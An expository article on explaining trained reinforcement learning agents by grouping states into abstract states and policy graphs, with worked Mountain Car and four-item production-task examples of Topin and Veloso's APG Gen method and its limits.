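# Explaining reinforcement learning agents through abstract states, and why those states are hard to interpret

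## What does it mean to explain a whole policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Nobody tells the agent which decision is right. It acts, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it sometimes receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it learns to act in ways that collect more reward. Such agents have beaten strong human players at Go, chess and poker. The best of them usually store what they have learned in a neural network, as a great many numerical weights that a person can't read as a plan.

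Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to make such agents understandable. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) reviews 189 studies, most of them from the preceding five years, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers. A small family of methods in this field sorts the situations an agent meets into a few groups, called abstract states, and describes the agent's behaviour as movement between them. Bekkemoen counted only eight studies that do this for agents that have already been trained.

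### The basic vocabulary

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment. It may be an image, but it is often a list of features with values, such as a speed or a yes-or-no fact. In each state the agent takes an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. The step from one state to the next is called a transition, and it may involve chance. The transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Researchers usually assume that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem.

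The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is its rule for acting. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, $\pi(s) = a$, while a stochastic policy gives a probability for each available action, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Run the policy in the environment and the result is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$; a single run from start to finish is an episode. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps is

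$$p(\tau \mid \pi) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $p_0$ gives the chances of the different starting states. Half of the factors in the product come from the policy and half from the environment, which matters a good deal for what follows.

Since rewards can arrive late, an agent needs some estimate of how promising a state is. The value function supplies it. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as an expected sum over all future steps, which written out term by term is

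$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots \;\middle|\; s_0 = s \,\right].$$

This is the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it keeps following its policy. Here $r_t$ is the reward for the step taken at time $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in the environment, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The related action-value function $Q_\pi(s, a)$ gives the expected total when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy.

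### Mountain Car

Mountain Car, a small standard task, illustrates these ideas. A car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag at the top of the right-hand hill. The state has two features, position (from −1.2 on the left to about 0.5 at the flag) and velocity (between −0.07 and 0.07, negative when the car moves left). At each step, the agent can push left, do nothing, or push right. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the flag, so the agent does best by getting there quickly.

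The engine is too weak to drive the car straight up the hill. In one step, a push changes the velocity by 0.001, while gravity on the steepest part of the slope changes it by 0.0025 in the other direction. A car that only pushes right from the valley floor climbs a little way, stalls and rolls back. To get over the top, it has to back up the left slope first, away from the flag, and then use the speed it gains on the way down. A good policy does this in around a hundred steps, while a poor one may need several hundred.

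The value function here reflects how many more steps the policy needs to reach the flag. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state from which it needs ten more steps has a value of about −9.6, and one from which it needs a hundred has a value of about −63. A state close to the flag can still have a poor value if the car lacks the speed to get there.

### One decision and the whole of the behaviour

Suppose the car is at position −0.5, drifting slowly left, and the policy pushes left. A local explanation covers that one decision. For instance, it might be that the negative velocity influenced the choice more than the position did. This may be correct, and it would help a programmer who suspected that the network was ignoring velocity, but it does not explain why driving away from the flag is ever a good idea.

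A global explanation describes how a policy behaves across many states. For a simple but adequate Mountain Car policy, it could be that the car pushes in whichever direction it is already moving, so each swing carries it higher until it clears the hill. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) use a medical example to contrast local and global explanations. A local explanation says why an agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient, while a global summary shows a range of patients, or the course of their illnesses, with the treatments the agent would assign to each.

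The difference between local and global explanations is one of degree. Bekkemoen classifies a method as local if its explanation generalises to a few states and as global if it reveals the agent's overall behaviour. A small decision tree explains each decision through a chain of yes-or-no tests leading to an action, and it is also short enough to read as a whole.

Local explanations are hard to combine into a global one, partly because there are so many of them. A hundred-step episode of Mountain Car yields a hundred local explanations, most of them nearly identical, and a car that starts elsewhere or with a different velocity yields another hundred. Amir and colleagues point out that in a larger task such as self-driving, the car's states combine speed, weather, road conditions and data from many sensors, so nobody could go through its behaviour state by state.

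Besides being numerous, local explanations usually leave out part of the formula for a trajectory. Each one lists the features that influence a single factor, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, at one moment. What the agent ends up doing depends just as much on the transition factors, which describe how the car moves from each state to the next. A reader with all hundred explanations would still have to work out how pushing left at step 5 makes it possible to reach the flag at step 100. Topin and Veloso make this complaint about the methods available when they wrote, which identify the features behind a decision but leave out the actions expected to follow, so a supervisor cannot judge the agent's overall competence. People are also poor at working out this missing information themselves. Amir and colleagues cite research on human-computer interaction which found that users' mental models of a system are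 incomplete and unstable, and that users have trouble "running" them to predict what the system will do.

One reply is to choose the local explanations carefully, as some methods do for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. These methods pick a small set of cases from different regions of the input space and explain each one. Amir and colleagues reject this approach for agents that act over time, arguing that it ignores the effects of decisions. Their objection seems right as far as it goes. Good coverage of the state space would show a reader what the car does on the left and right slopes, but not that it visits the left slope in order to get up the right one.

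Even a fully readable policy partly shares this weakness. Bekkemoen gives an example of a rule that another group's method learned for Mountain Car: if the car is on the right slope and moving fast to the right, accelerate to the right. The rule is clear, but it only describes how to react to the present state, and Bekkemoen notes that inspecting such a policy is not enough to reveal the short-term or long-term consequences of its actions. In the one-sentence account above, the words about each swing going higher come from knowledge of the hill, not from the policy.

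### Clips of behaviour

The other main way to explain a policy globally is to show selected pieces of it in action. The best-known method is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018. It scores each state by how much the choice of action matters there,

$$I(s) = \max_a Q_\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q_\pi(s,a),$$

the gap between the best and the worst available action. It then takes high-scoring states and, as Saulières describes, builds a short sequence around each one, with some of the states that came before and after, so that the viewer has context. A variant also checks that the clips are not too alike. In Mountain Car a high score might go to a state where the car is climbing towards the flag with barely enough speed, since one wrong push there could send it back down for another swing.

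This is efficient, and it may be the right tool for someone who mainly worries about dangerous moments. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) object that the scoring favours extreme situations and that the clips do not help a viewer understand how the behaviours fit together, especially when the selected moments are far apart in time. Topin and a co-author, Veloso, had already proposed a rival kind of explanation, so they are not neutral. Still, the objection about how behaviours fit together follows from the method, because HIGHLIGHTS selects moments and its output does not record how the agent gets from one clip to the next.

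### Grouping the states

State abstraction keeps those connections and gives up detail instead. Formally, a state abstraction is a function

$$l : S \to B$$

from the set $S$ of original states to a much smaller set $B = \{b_1, \dots, b_k\}$ of abstract states. Each original state goes to exactly one abstract state, so the groups cover everything and do not overlap. The member states of a group $b$ are all those that the function sends there, $\{s \in S : l(s) = b\}$. Topin and Veloso use this notation and say that an agent "is in" abstract state $b$ when its current state $s$ has $l(s) = b$.

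For Mountain Car, a very simple abstraction maps every state with negative velocity to $b_1$ and every other state to $b_2$, which reduces infinitely many combinations of position and velocity to two groups. A finer abstraction might also separate the left side of the valley from the right, giving four groups. We can then follow the car through an episode and record only which group it is in and when it changes group. A policy graph is built from these records.

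The definition puts no condition on what the groups mean. The groups in the example are easy to name because a person chose them with names in mind. A computer that groups states by a numerical measure of similarity produces only labels such as "group 1" and "group 2" and a list of member states for each, so the reader has to work out what the members have in common.

Abstraction was first developed to help agents learn rather than to explain their behaviour. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, requires that an abstraction can still represent near-optimal behaviour, that agents can construct it efficiently, and that it reduces the time they spend on planning or learning. A grouping of states could meet all three requirements and still be unintelligible to people. Topin and Veloso stress that abstractions for learning are usually built before or during training,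 whereas theirs is built afterwards and serves only to explain what a finished policy does.

### How accurate is the explanation?

Any such simplification may misdescribe the policy, and the usual check is fidelity. Bekkemoen defines it as the extent to which an explanation accurately explains the model. In practice one commonly measures how often the explanation predicts the action that the policy takes. If $\hat\pi(s)$ is the predicted action, then over $N$ test states

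$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat\pi(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\right],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Some papers call the same quantity faithfulness.

The two-group abstraction from earlier predicts "push left" for $b_1$ and "push right" for $b_2$. Suppose a trained network mostly does this, but starts pushing right a little early when the car is already high on the left slope. If the prediction matches the network in 940 of 1,000 test states, fidelity is 0.94. With a single group, the explanation would have to predict the same action everywhere and would score much lower. With a separate group for each state, the explanation of a deterministic policy could score perfectly, but it would be as long as the policy itself. Bekkemoen describes state abstraction as a trade-off between fidelity and complexity, and sees no settled way to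 choose the number of groups.

The number depends on the test states, and errors in situations the agent rarely meets may matter less than errors in common ones. An explanation can also match the agent's actions without capturing the reasons for them. Bekkemoen notes that a simplified copy of a policy can reproduce its choices without following its internal logic, and the same applies to a grouping of states that predicts those choices well.

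### Who is asking, and what they ask

How good an explanation is also depends on who receives it. Bekkemoen argues that one can discuss explainability meaningfully only with a specific stakeholder in mind, such as a developer, a domain expert or an end user. Other stakeholders include operators who supervise a running agent and auditors who check one before use. A developer wants to find and fix faults, an operator has to decide how far to trust the agent, and a domain expert may hope to learn something new about the problem. Some frameworks group stakeholders by role and others by expertise, and a person's role does not always indicate how much machine learning they know.

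Bekkemoen also sorts the questions stakeholders ask into six types. Applied to Mountain Car they look like this:

| Type | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How | How the agent works overall | How does the car get up the hill? |
| What | What the agent did or will do | What will the car do over the next fifty steps? |
| Why | The reason for a particular action | Why did it push left just now? |
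| Why not | The reason it did not act otherwise | Why didn't it push right? |
| What if | Behaviour in a hypothetical situation | What would it do if it started halfway up the right slope? |
| How to | The change that would produce a given action | What would have to be different for it to push right here? |

The review recommends state abstraction for "how" and "what" questions. This fits the method well, because groups of states and the transitions between them give an overview of the behaviour and some basis for predicting what comes next. For "why" questions, Bekkemoen instead recommends methods that measure the influence of features, policies in the form of rules or trees, and methods that break the expected reward into understandable parts.

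That division of labour is hard to maintain. The statement that the car "moves from group 1 to group 2" answers a "what" question only if the reader knows what the groups are. Once readers look inside a group, they are likely to ask why the policy treats these states alike. That is also a "why" question, but it concerns a whole set of states, and none of the six types quite covers it.

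## How does a graph of abstract states summarise a policy?

Topin and Veloso call their version of the policy graph an Abstract Policy Graph. It has one node for each abstract state, labelled with the action the agent takes there. Each arrow, or edge, is labelled with the probability that this action leads to a particular other node. The graph is a Markov chain, a set of nodes with fixed probabilities of moving between them. A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open, but here the policy fixes the action, so the graph describes what the agent will do rather than everything it could do.

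Ideally, the member states of a node would be interchangeable. Topin and Veloso call two states interchangeable if, at every future step, the agent's probability of taking each action is about the same whichever state it started from. Checking this directly would mean following the policy from every state indefinitely, so their algorithm, APG Gen, uses the value function instead. The value function already averages over everything that happens later, and most trained agents have one. States with similar values lead to similar rewards, so the agent probably treats them alike.

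### A four-item production task

Topin and Veloso tested the method on PrereqWorld, a family of invented manufacturing tasks. The agent has to make a particular item, and some items need others as ingredients. It can hold at most one of each item. A state has one feature per item, which is 1 if the agent holds the item and 0 if it doesn't. Making an item normally uses up its ingredients, but a parameter $\rho$ can give each ingredient a chance of not being used up.

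The paper's smallest instance has four items and $\rho = 0$, so making an item always uses up its ingredients. The goal is item 1, which requires items 3 and 4. Item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. Item 2 also requires items 3 and 4, but no item requires it, so making it only wastes ingredients. Nothing changes if the agent tries to make an item it already holds or lacks the ingredients for. Every action gives a reward of −1, except that making item 1 gives 0 and ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$).

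An agent that starts with nothing finishes fastest by making item 4, then item 3 (which uses up item 4), then item 4 again, and finally item 1. Each of the first three actions gives a reward of −1, so the state with no items has a value of −3. An agent that starts with item 4 saves one action, so its state has a value of −2. With item 3 alone, the agent must make item 4 before it can finish, so the value is −1. With both, it can make item 1 immediately, so the value is 0. Holding item 2 does not change any of these values.

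Four items give sixteen states, and the eight that include item 1 end the episode. The table shows the other eight under the best policy. The digits stand for items 1 to 4 in order.

| Items held, ignoring item 2 | States | Value | Action | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither 3 nor 4 | 0000, 0100 | −3 | Make item 4 | 0001, 0101 |
| Item 4 only | 0001, 0101 | −2 | Make item 3 | 0010, 0110 |
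| Item 3 only | 0010, 0110 | −1 | Make item 4 | 0011, 0111 |
| Items 3 and 4 | 0011, 0111 | 0 | Make item 1 | 1000, 1100 (end) |

A person would sort the states in this table into four groups, one per row, but APG Gen has to find its groups from records of behaviour.

### Sorting the states

APG Gen starts from a list of recorded transitions, each containing a state, the action the agent took, the next state, the reward, and whether the episode ended. The transitions can come from training, since the agent produces them anyway. But the agent's policy changes during training, so APG Gen discards any transition where the finished policy would have acted differently.

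It then sorts the remaining records by action. With one transition for each of the eight states, this gives a "make item 4" group of four states, a "make item 3" group of two and a "make item 1" group of two. Because every state in a group shares the same action, the graph will give the right current action in every recorded state if the policy is deterministic. Its fidelity on those states is then already 1 before the value function is used.

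Next, APG Gen measures how much each feature matters within each group. For a yes-or-no feature $f$ and a group $c$, the score is

$$I_f(c) = (q_{f0} - q_{f1})\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}.$$

Here $q_{f0}$ is the average value of the states in the group where the feature is 0, and $q_{f1}$ is the average where it is 1. $p_{f0}$ and $p_{f1}$ are the shares of the group with each setting. The score is 0 if the two averages are equal or if the feature never varies within the group. A negative score means that states with the feature have higher values, but only the size of the score affects the sorting.

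In the "make item 4" group, half of the states lack item 3 and have a value of −3. The other half hold it and have a value of −1. The score for item 3 is therefore

$$I_3 = \bigl(-3 - (-1)\bigr)\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = -2 \times 0.5 = -1,$$

which has size 1. The states without item 2 have values of −3 and −1, an average of −2, and the states with item 2 have the same average, so item 2 scores 0. Items 1 and 4 are absent from the whole group and also score 0. In the "make item 3" and "make item 1" groups all states have the same value, so no feature scores anything.

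APG Gen then finds the largest score in any group. If that score exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, the algorithm splits the group in two according to whether the scored feature is 0 or 1, then recalculates the scores in both halves. It repeats this until no score exceeds $\varepsilon$. The process has to end because a feature that has split a group is constant in each half and cannot split either half again. The splits also give each abstract state a membership condition, such as "the agent makes item 4 and lacks item 3".

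APG Gen is quick because it works with yes-or-no features, but someone may have to supply them. For Mountain Car, a person would first have to turn position and velocity into statements such as "left of the valley floor" or "moving left", and APG Gen could split states only by those statements. The value function can still use the original numbers, because the statements are used only to sort the states. Milani and colleagues list the need for yes-or-no features as an assumption that future work might relax.

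### Drawing the edges

The edge probabilities come from counting. For two abstract states $b$ and $b'$,

$$P(b \to b') = \frac{\text{number of recorded transitions from } b \text{ into } b'}{\text{number of recorded transitions from } b}.$$

Transitions that end the episode lead to an extra terminal node. APG Gen gives this node an edge to itself with probability 1, because the probabilities on the edges leaving each node of a Markov chain must add up to 1. If a task never ends, no other node has an edge to the terminal node.

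Topin and Veloso prove that, in the worst case, the time to build the graph grows in proportion to $|F|^2 \times N$, where $|F|$ is the number of features and $N$ the number of recorded transitions. Scoring every feature in a group takes one pass through its transitions, with a small calculation per feature for each transition. Each split fixes one more feature, so a transition can go through at most $|F|$ rounds of scoring. The graph can still be large, because each additional feature that matters can double the number of groups.

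### Two thresholds, two graphs

The threshold $\varepsilon$ determines how detailed the graph is. Topin and Veloso suggest setting it to the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions. In PrereqWorld a wasted action adds exactly one step, so they set $\varepsilon = 1$. The largest score in the four-item task is also exactly 1, which does not exceed the threshold, so APG Gen leaves the "make item 4" group whole. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it splits the group by item 3.

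| Threshold | Node | Member states | Next node (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | Make item 4 | 0000, 0100, 0010, 0110 | Make item 3 (0.5), make item 1 (0.5) |
| | Make item 3 | 0001, 0101 | Make item 4 (1) |
| | Make item 1 | 0011, 0111 | End (1) |
| $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Make item 4, lacking item 3 | 0000, 0100 | Make item 3 (1) |
| | Make item 3 | 0001, 0101 | Make item 4, holding item 3 (1) |
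| | Make item 4, holding item 3 | 0010, 0110 | Make item 1 (1) |
| | Make item 1 | 0011, 0111 | End (1) |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the graph is a straight line that reproduces the plan exactly. With $\varepsilon = 1$ it contains a loop. From "make item 4", the agent goes to "make item 3" half the time, then always returns to "make item 4". Taken literally, the graph implies that an agent at "make item 4" has a 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of making item 3 at least twice before it finishes. The real agent never does this, because once it has made item 3, it keeps it until it makes item 1, so the next item 4 always leads straight to the finish.

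The false loop also makes the task look longer than it is. Let $E$ be the expected number of actions left at "make item 4". The agent takes one action there, and then either finishes with one more or makes item 3 and comes back:

$$E = 1 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1 + E), \qquad \text{so } E = 4.$$

The agent actually needs four actions if it lacks item 3 and two if it already has it, an average of three. At "make item 3", the graph implies five remaining actions, but the agent needs three.

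None of this lowers the graph's fidelity, because the graph gives the correct current action in all eight states. But the "make item 4" group fails Topin and Veloso's own definition of interchangeable states after a single step. From 0000 the agent makes item 4 and then item 3, whereas from 0010 it makes item 4 and then item 1.

The fault lies partly in their guideline for $\varepsilon$, which treats the score as the expected change in value when a feature switches from 0 to 1. *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009) introduced the score to rank the features behind the output of any predictive program. It shows that, for a yes-or-no feature, the score equals the expected change in output when the feature moves by one standard deviation. For a feature coded as 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}$, which is never more than 0.5. That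 is why a gap of two steps in value produces a score of only 1.

Separating evenly divided states whose values differ by more than one step would require an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, and lopsided groups would require an even lower one. If only one state in a hundred has a feature, the square root is about 0.1, so the values have to differ by about ten steps before the score reaches 1. A rare condition that changes the agent's prospects considerably could easily stay hidden inside a node.

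The guideline may also be hard to apply in environments such as Mountain Car, where two different pushes will often get the car to the flag in the same number of steps. The smallest difference between the best and second-best actions may therefore be zero. If so, APG Gen would split on every feature with a nonzero score.

Lowering the threshold does not always split a group that mixes different kinds of state, because the algorithm scores one feature at a time. Topin and Veloso reason that if a group mixes two kinds of state, at least one feature should have a high score. This fails when features matter only in combination. Suppose a group contains the four combinations of two features, and the value is −1 when exactly one of them is present and −3 otherwise. The average is −2 with or without either feature, so both scores are 0 and no threshold will split the group.

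The opposite error can occur when a feature scores highly only because it tends to appear together with one that matters. Zien and colleagues wanted this behaviour so that their measure would not pick arbitrarily among related features, but in a policy graph it can produce misleading splits. For example, if the recordings of "make item 4" covered only 0000 and 0110, the useless item 2 would score exactly as high as item 3.

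### What the current node leaves out

The $\varepsilon = 1$ graph is wrong because it assumes that the next abstract state depends only on the current one, which Topin and Veloso call a Markov assumption. Even where this holds for the original states, it often fails for groups of them, because the agent's route into a group can indicate which member state it is in. An agent that reaches "make item 4" from "make item 3" certainly holds item 3, while one that starts an episode at "make item 4" may not. The graph gives both the same even chance of going on to "make item 3".

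*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a simple example of the problem. From a starting state, action *a* leads to state 2a and action *b* leads to state 2b. State 2a then leads to state 3, and state 2b leads to state 4. Once 2a and 2b form a single group, the probability of going from that group to state 3 is 1 or 0, depending on which action the agent took one step earlier. A single probability for the group can only be an average over its member states, which makes the model less faithful. Vereecken and colleagues add that the same grouping allows many different averages, depending on how much weight each member state gets.

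APG Gen takes its edge weights from the recordings. The probabilities of 0.5 in the four-item graph assume one transition per state. Suppose instead that the agent runs one full episode from each of the eight starting states and we count every step. The "make item 4" group then contains six transitions from states with item 3 and only two from states without it, because the agent also passes through the states with item 3 when it starts earlier in the plan. The edge to "make item 1" rises to 0.75 and the edge to "make item 3" falls to 0.25, although the task, the policy and the groups have not changed.

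Actions in the four-item task are deterministic, so these fractions arise only because the node mixes two kinds of state. In a task with real randomness, a probability of 0.5 could come from chance events, mixed states or both, and the graph does not show which. The difference matters to an operator, who cannot know the result of a chance event in advance but could tell where the agent will go after "make item 4" by checking what it is holding.

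Averaging does no harm if all the member states of a node have the same probability of moving to each other node. For any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group, and for every group $b'$, this requires

$$\sum_{s' \in b'} p\bigl(s' \mid s_1, \pi(s_1)\bigr) = \sum_{s' \in b'} p\bigl(s' \mid s_2, \pi(s_2)\bigr).$$

The condition, known as lumpability, goes back to the mathematicians Kemeny and Snell in 1960. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a paper on where to place inspections in multi-stage processes, points out that one can always satisfy it by adding abstract states. One extra node is enough in the four-item task, but a less orderly task might need nearly as many nodes as states, and the graph would then no longer summarise anything. APG Gen does not check the condition. It splits on differences in value, and two states with equal values can still lead to different groups.

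### Reading a graph

Even with these errors, the graph shows how abstract states follow one another. Topin and Veloso suggest using it to examine common routes and loops, predict the agent's next actions, and verify that certain features don't affect its behaviour.

The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities along its edges. To predict further ahead, one can put all the edge probabilities into a matrix $P$, with a row for each node, and describe the agent's present node by a row vector $p_0$ containing a single 1. After $n$ steps the probabilities of being in each node are

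$$p_n = p_0 P^n.$$

Adding up the entries for nodes that share an action gives the probability of that action. Starting from "make item 3", the $\varepsilon = 1$ graph correctly predicts that the agent will make item 4 next. It then assigns equal probability to items 3 and 1, although the agent always makes item 1.

A loop in the graph may mean that the agent is stuck. In PrereqWorld, for example, a faulty policy might keep trying to make an item that the agent already holds. The state would not change, so the graph would show an edge from a node back to itself. A loop can also be an artefact of averaging, as in the four-item task, so a developer who finds one should check it against the recordings.

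The absence of a loop in the graph is better evidence than the presence of one. Averaging can create routes that the agent never takes, but every recorded transition adds to an edge, so any loop in the recordings also appears in the graph.

Identifying irrelevant features from a graph requires more caution, because a missing split shows only that the feature's score did not exceed the threshold. Neither of the four-item graphs splits on item 2, which is irrelevant. But the $\varepsilon = 1$ graph does not split on item 3 either, even though whether the agent holds item 3 determines what it does after making item 4.

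The method works well in a larger example from Topin and Veloso, which has eight items. One node contains every unfinished state in which the agent holds items 2 and 3. The other five items may be present or absent, so the node stands for $2^5 = 32$ states. The agent always makes item 1 in these states, and in this version of the task items 2 and 3 are exactly the ingredients of item 1. A supervisor who knows the recipes can therefore confirm that the policy has learned the right rule.

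This check relies on the node's membership condition, but the drawing of the graph shows only a number and an action for each node. *CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022), which presents a rival method that labels nodes in words, calls a graph of this kind "not interpretable beyond its shape". That is too harsh on the method as a whole, since anyone can look up the conditions, but it is fair to the drawing. When McCalmone and colleagues gave people such a graph of Mountain Car, hardly anyone could match a scene from the task to the right node.

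### How well do the predictions hold up?

Topin and Veloso tested the Markov assumption on PrereqWorld tasks with 15 items. These have 32,768 states, half of them unfinished, and APG Gen received half as many transitions as there were unfinished states. For each setting, they generated 100 random tasks and used the graph to make 1,000 predictions in each of the probability of each action $n$ steps ahead. They then compared the predictions with the true probabilities. In tasks without randomness, the predictions were consistently correct. In two sets of tasks where ingredients sometimes survived, accuracy declined steadily as $n$ grew, with no sudden drop. They concluded that the assumption was reasonable and attributed the decline to averaging.

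The perfect result for tasks without randomness is puzzling, because the four-item task has no randomness and its $\varepsilon = 1$ graph makes a wrong prediction within two steps. Perhaps their program also split groups whose score equalled the threshold, which would remove this loop. Or such groups may be uncommon in randomly generated recipes. In any case, the test cannot guarantee correct predictions for every task without randomness.

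To test graph size, Topin and Veloso varied the number of items so that the number of states ranged from 32 to 1,073,741,824. The number of states doubles with each added item, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. They infer that the size of a graph depends more on how many actions a task requires than on how many states it has. This is plausible, and it would help with large tasks that are quick to complete. But the result also reflects how they built the tasks, since they kept the expected number of actions within 10% of twice the number of items, so even a task with a billion states takes only about sixty actions.

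PrereqWorld is also a favourable test in other ways. Topin and Veloso consider it suitable for explanation partly because it contains sets of states that call for identical treatment. Its features are yes-or-no from the start, and each has an obvious meaning. There was also a lot of recorded data, which even a small graph required. For the largest tasks, a sample half the size of the set of unfinished states comes to about 268 million transitions. Recordings of an agent in a realistic task would usually cover a much smaller share of its states.

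The agents were also unusual because Topin and Veloso used value iteration instead of training neural networks. Value iteration repeatedly recalculates the value of every state, using known transition probabilities, until the values stop changing. This gives APG Gen exact values, whereas a neural network only estimates them. Errors in those estimates could cause splits where there is no real difference or hide a difference that matters. The experiments do not show how often this would happen.

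Some evidence on trained networks comes from Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, an extended version of the CAPS work. They compared the fidelity of three kinds of policy graph on five small standard tasks, including Mountain Car, over about 2,000 steps per task. Their own graphs matched or beat Topin and Veloso's on every task except Cliffworld, a grid task. Liu and colleagues attribute that exception to a policy so close to deterministic that Topin and Veloso's method, APG Gen, could in effect memorise which action went with which state. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and they scored only predictions of the current action, not predictions several steps ahead.

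Liu and colleagues also warn that Topin and Veloso's graphs can quickly become too large when the policy is stochastic or the environment is big. This is consistent with the PrereqWorld result, because few environments have blocks of interchangeable states as large as PrereqWorld's. In their own graphs, they found that more nodes represented the transitions more accurately, which is the same trade-off between size and accuracy as in the two four-item graphs.

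Topin and Veloso used the number of nodes to estimate how easy a graph would be to interpret, but their experiments included no human readers. When they published the method, they were still running a user study of different ways to present the graphs, and they listed making the explanations easier for non-experts as future work.

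## On what grounds are states counted as similar?

APG Gen groups states if the agent takes the same action in them and no single feature separates high values from low ones. Other methods compare the positions of the states, what happens after them, or the activity inside the agent's network. The phrase "the policy treats these states alike" can describe the groups from any of these methods, but its meaning and the groups themselves differ between methods.

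### Five states of Mountain Car

Suppose the car always pushes in the direction it is moving, and pushes right if it is at rest. For each of five states, the table gives the number of steps the car needs to reach the flag and the state's value with $\gamma = 0.99$.

| State | Position | Velocity | Action | Steps to the flag | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 (right slope) | 0.04 | Push right | 6 | −5.9 |
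| B | 0.3 (right slope) | 0.002 | Push right | 77 | −53.9 |
| C | −0.5 (valley floor) | −0.02 | Push left | 73 | −52.0 |
| D | −0.5 (valley floor) | 0.049 | Push right | 25 | −22.2 |
| E | −0.9 (left slope) | −0.017 | Push left | 55 | −42.5 |

Three simple criteria sort them in three ways.

| Criterion | Groups |
|---|---|
| Action | C and E; A, B and D |
| Value, split at the widest gap | A and D; B, C and E |
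| Position | A and B; C and D; E alone |

No two states are grouped together under all three criteria. A and B come close, since the car is in the same place and pushes right in both. But from A it reaches the flag almost at once, while from B it stalls, rolls back across the valley to the far left edge and has to start its run again.

### The same action

The simplest rule is to group states in which the policy chooses the same action. This gives perfect fidelity for any deterministic policy, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Even with an untrained network that pushes left or right for no good reason, the states would divide just as cleanly into two groups.

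The rule also makes it circular to explain an action by naming its group. If group 1 contains all the states in which the car pushes left, then "the car pushed left because it was in group 1" means that it pushed left because it pushed left. This is easy to miss because "group 1" sounds like a kind of situation. The explanation becomes informative only when someone describes the group without mentioning the action. For example, "the car pushes left because its velocity is negative" is informative because it would be false if some states in the group had a positive velocity.

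Other criteria have the same problem with different quantities. If states are grouped by value, membership of a low-value group cannot explain why a state has a low value. In general, a group cannot explain the quantity used to define it, though it may help to explain something else.

### Similar value

Grouping by value puts B and C together because the car takes about as long to reach the flag from either state, although it gets there differently. From C, it pushes left 31 times to climb the left slope and then right 42 times to reach the flag, which is the standard way to solve the task. From B, it pushes right 4 times before it stalls, then left 34 times, then right 39 times. A developer might be content with C but want to know how the car got into B.

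States with very different futures can have the same value, because value is a sum and different rewards can add up to the same total. Value is also an average, so a state that certainly leads to a total of −50 has the same value as one with an even chance of −10 or −90, though an operator would hardly consider them similar.

One remedy is to compare the whole distribution of possible totals, as *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does for state-action pairs. This would separate the safe state from the gamble, but it would not separate two Mountain Car states that both need exactly 73 steps, because each has only one possible total, the same for both.

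APG Gen avoids merging B with C because it groups states by action before it compares their values. Grouping by both is stricter than grouping by either alone, but the method still compares the current action and a summary of the future rather than the future itself.

### The same future

Bisimulation is the standard formal notion of two states having the same future. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the usual definition. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ may share a group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $b'$,

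$$r(s_1,a) = r(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in b'} p(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in b'} p(s' \mid s_2, a).$$

For two states to be grouped together, every action must give the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group. The second requirement is the lumpability condition, extended from the agent's policy to every action it could take. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a relation that compares scenes by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignores the wallpaper.

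In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman ranked five criteria by strictness, with bisimulation as the strictest. Abel restates their result that any grouping which satisfies a stricter criterion also satisfies the looser ones. The four-item production task shows how much the criteria differ. Here is the coarsest grouping of its eight unfinished states that each criterion allows.

| What states in a group must share | Groups in the four-item task | Number |
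|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action (bisimulation) | Every state alone | 8 |
| Expected total for every action, under every policy | Every state alone | 8 |
| Expected total for every action, under the best policy | 0000 and 0100; 0001 and 0101; 0010 and 0110; 0011; 0111 | 5 |
| The best action and its expected total | 0000 and 0100; 0001 and 0101; 0010 and 0110; 0011 and 0111 | 4 |
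| The best action only | 0000, 0100, 0010 and 0110; 0001 and 0101; 0011 and 0111 | 3 |

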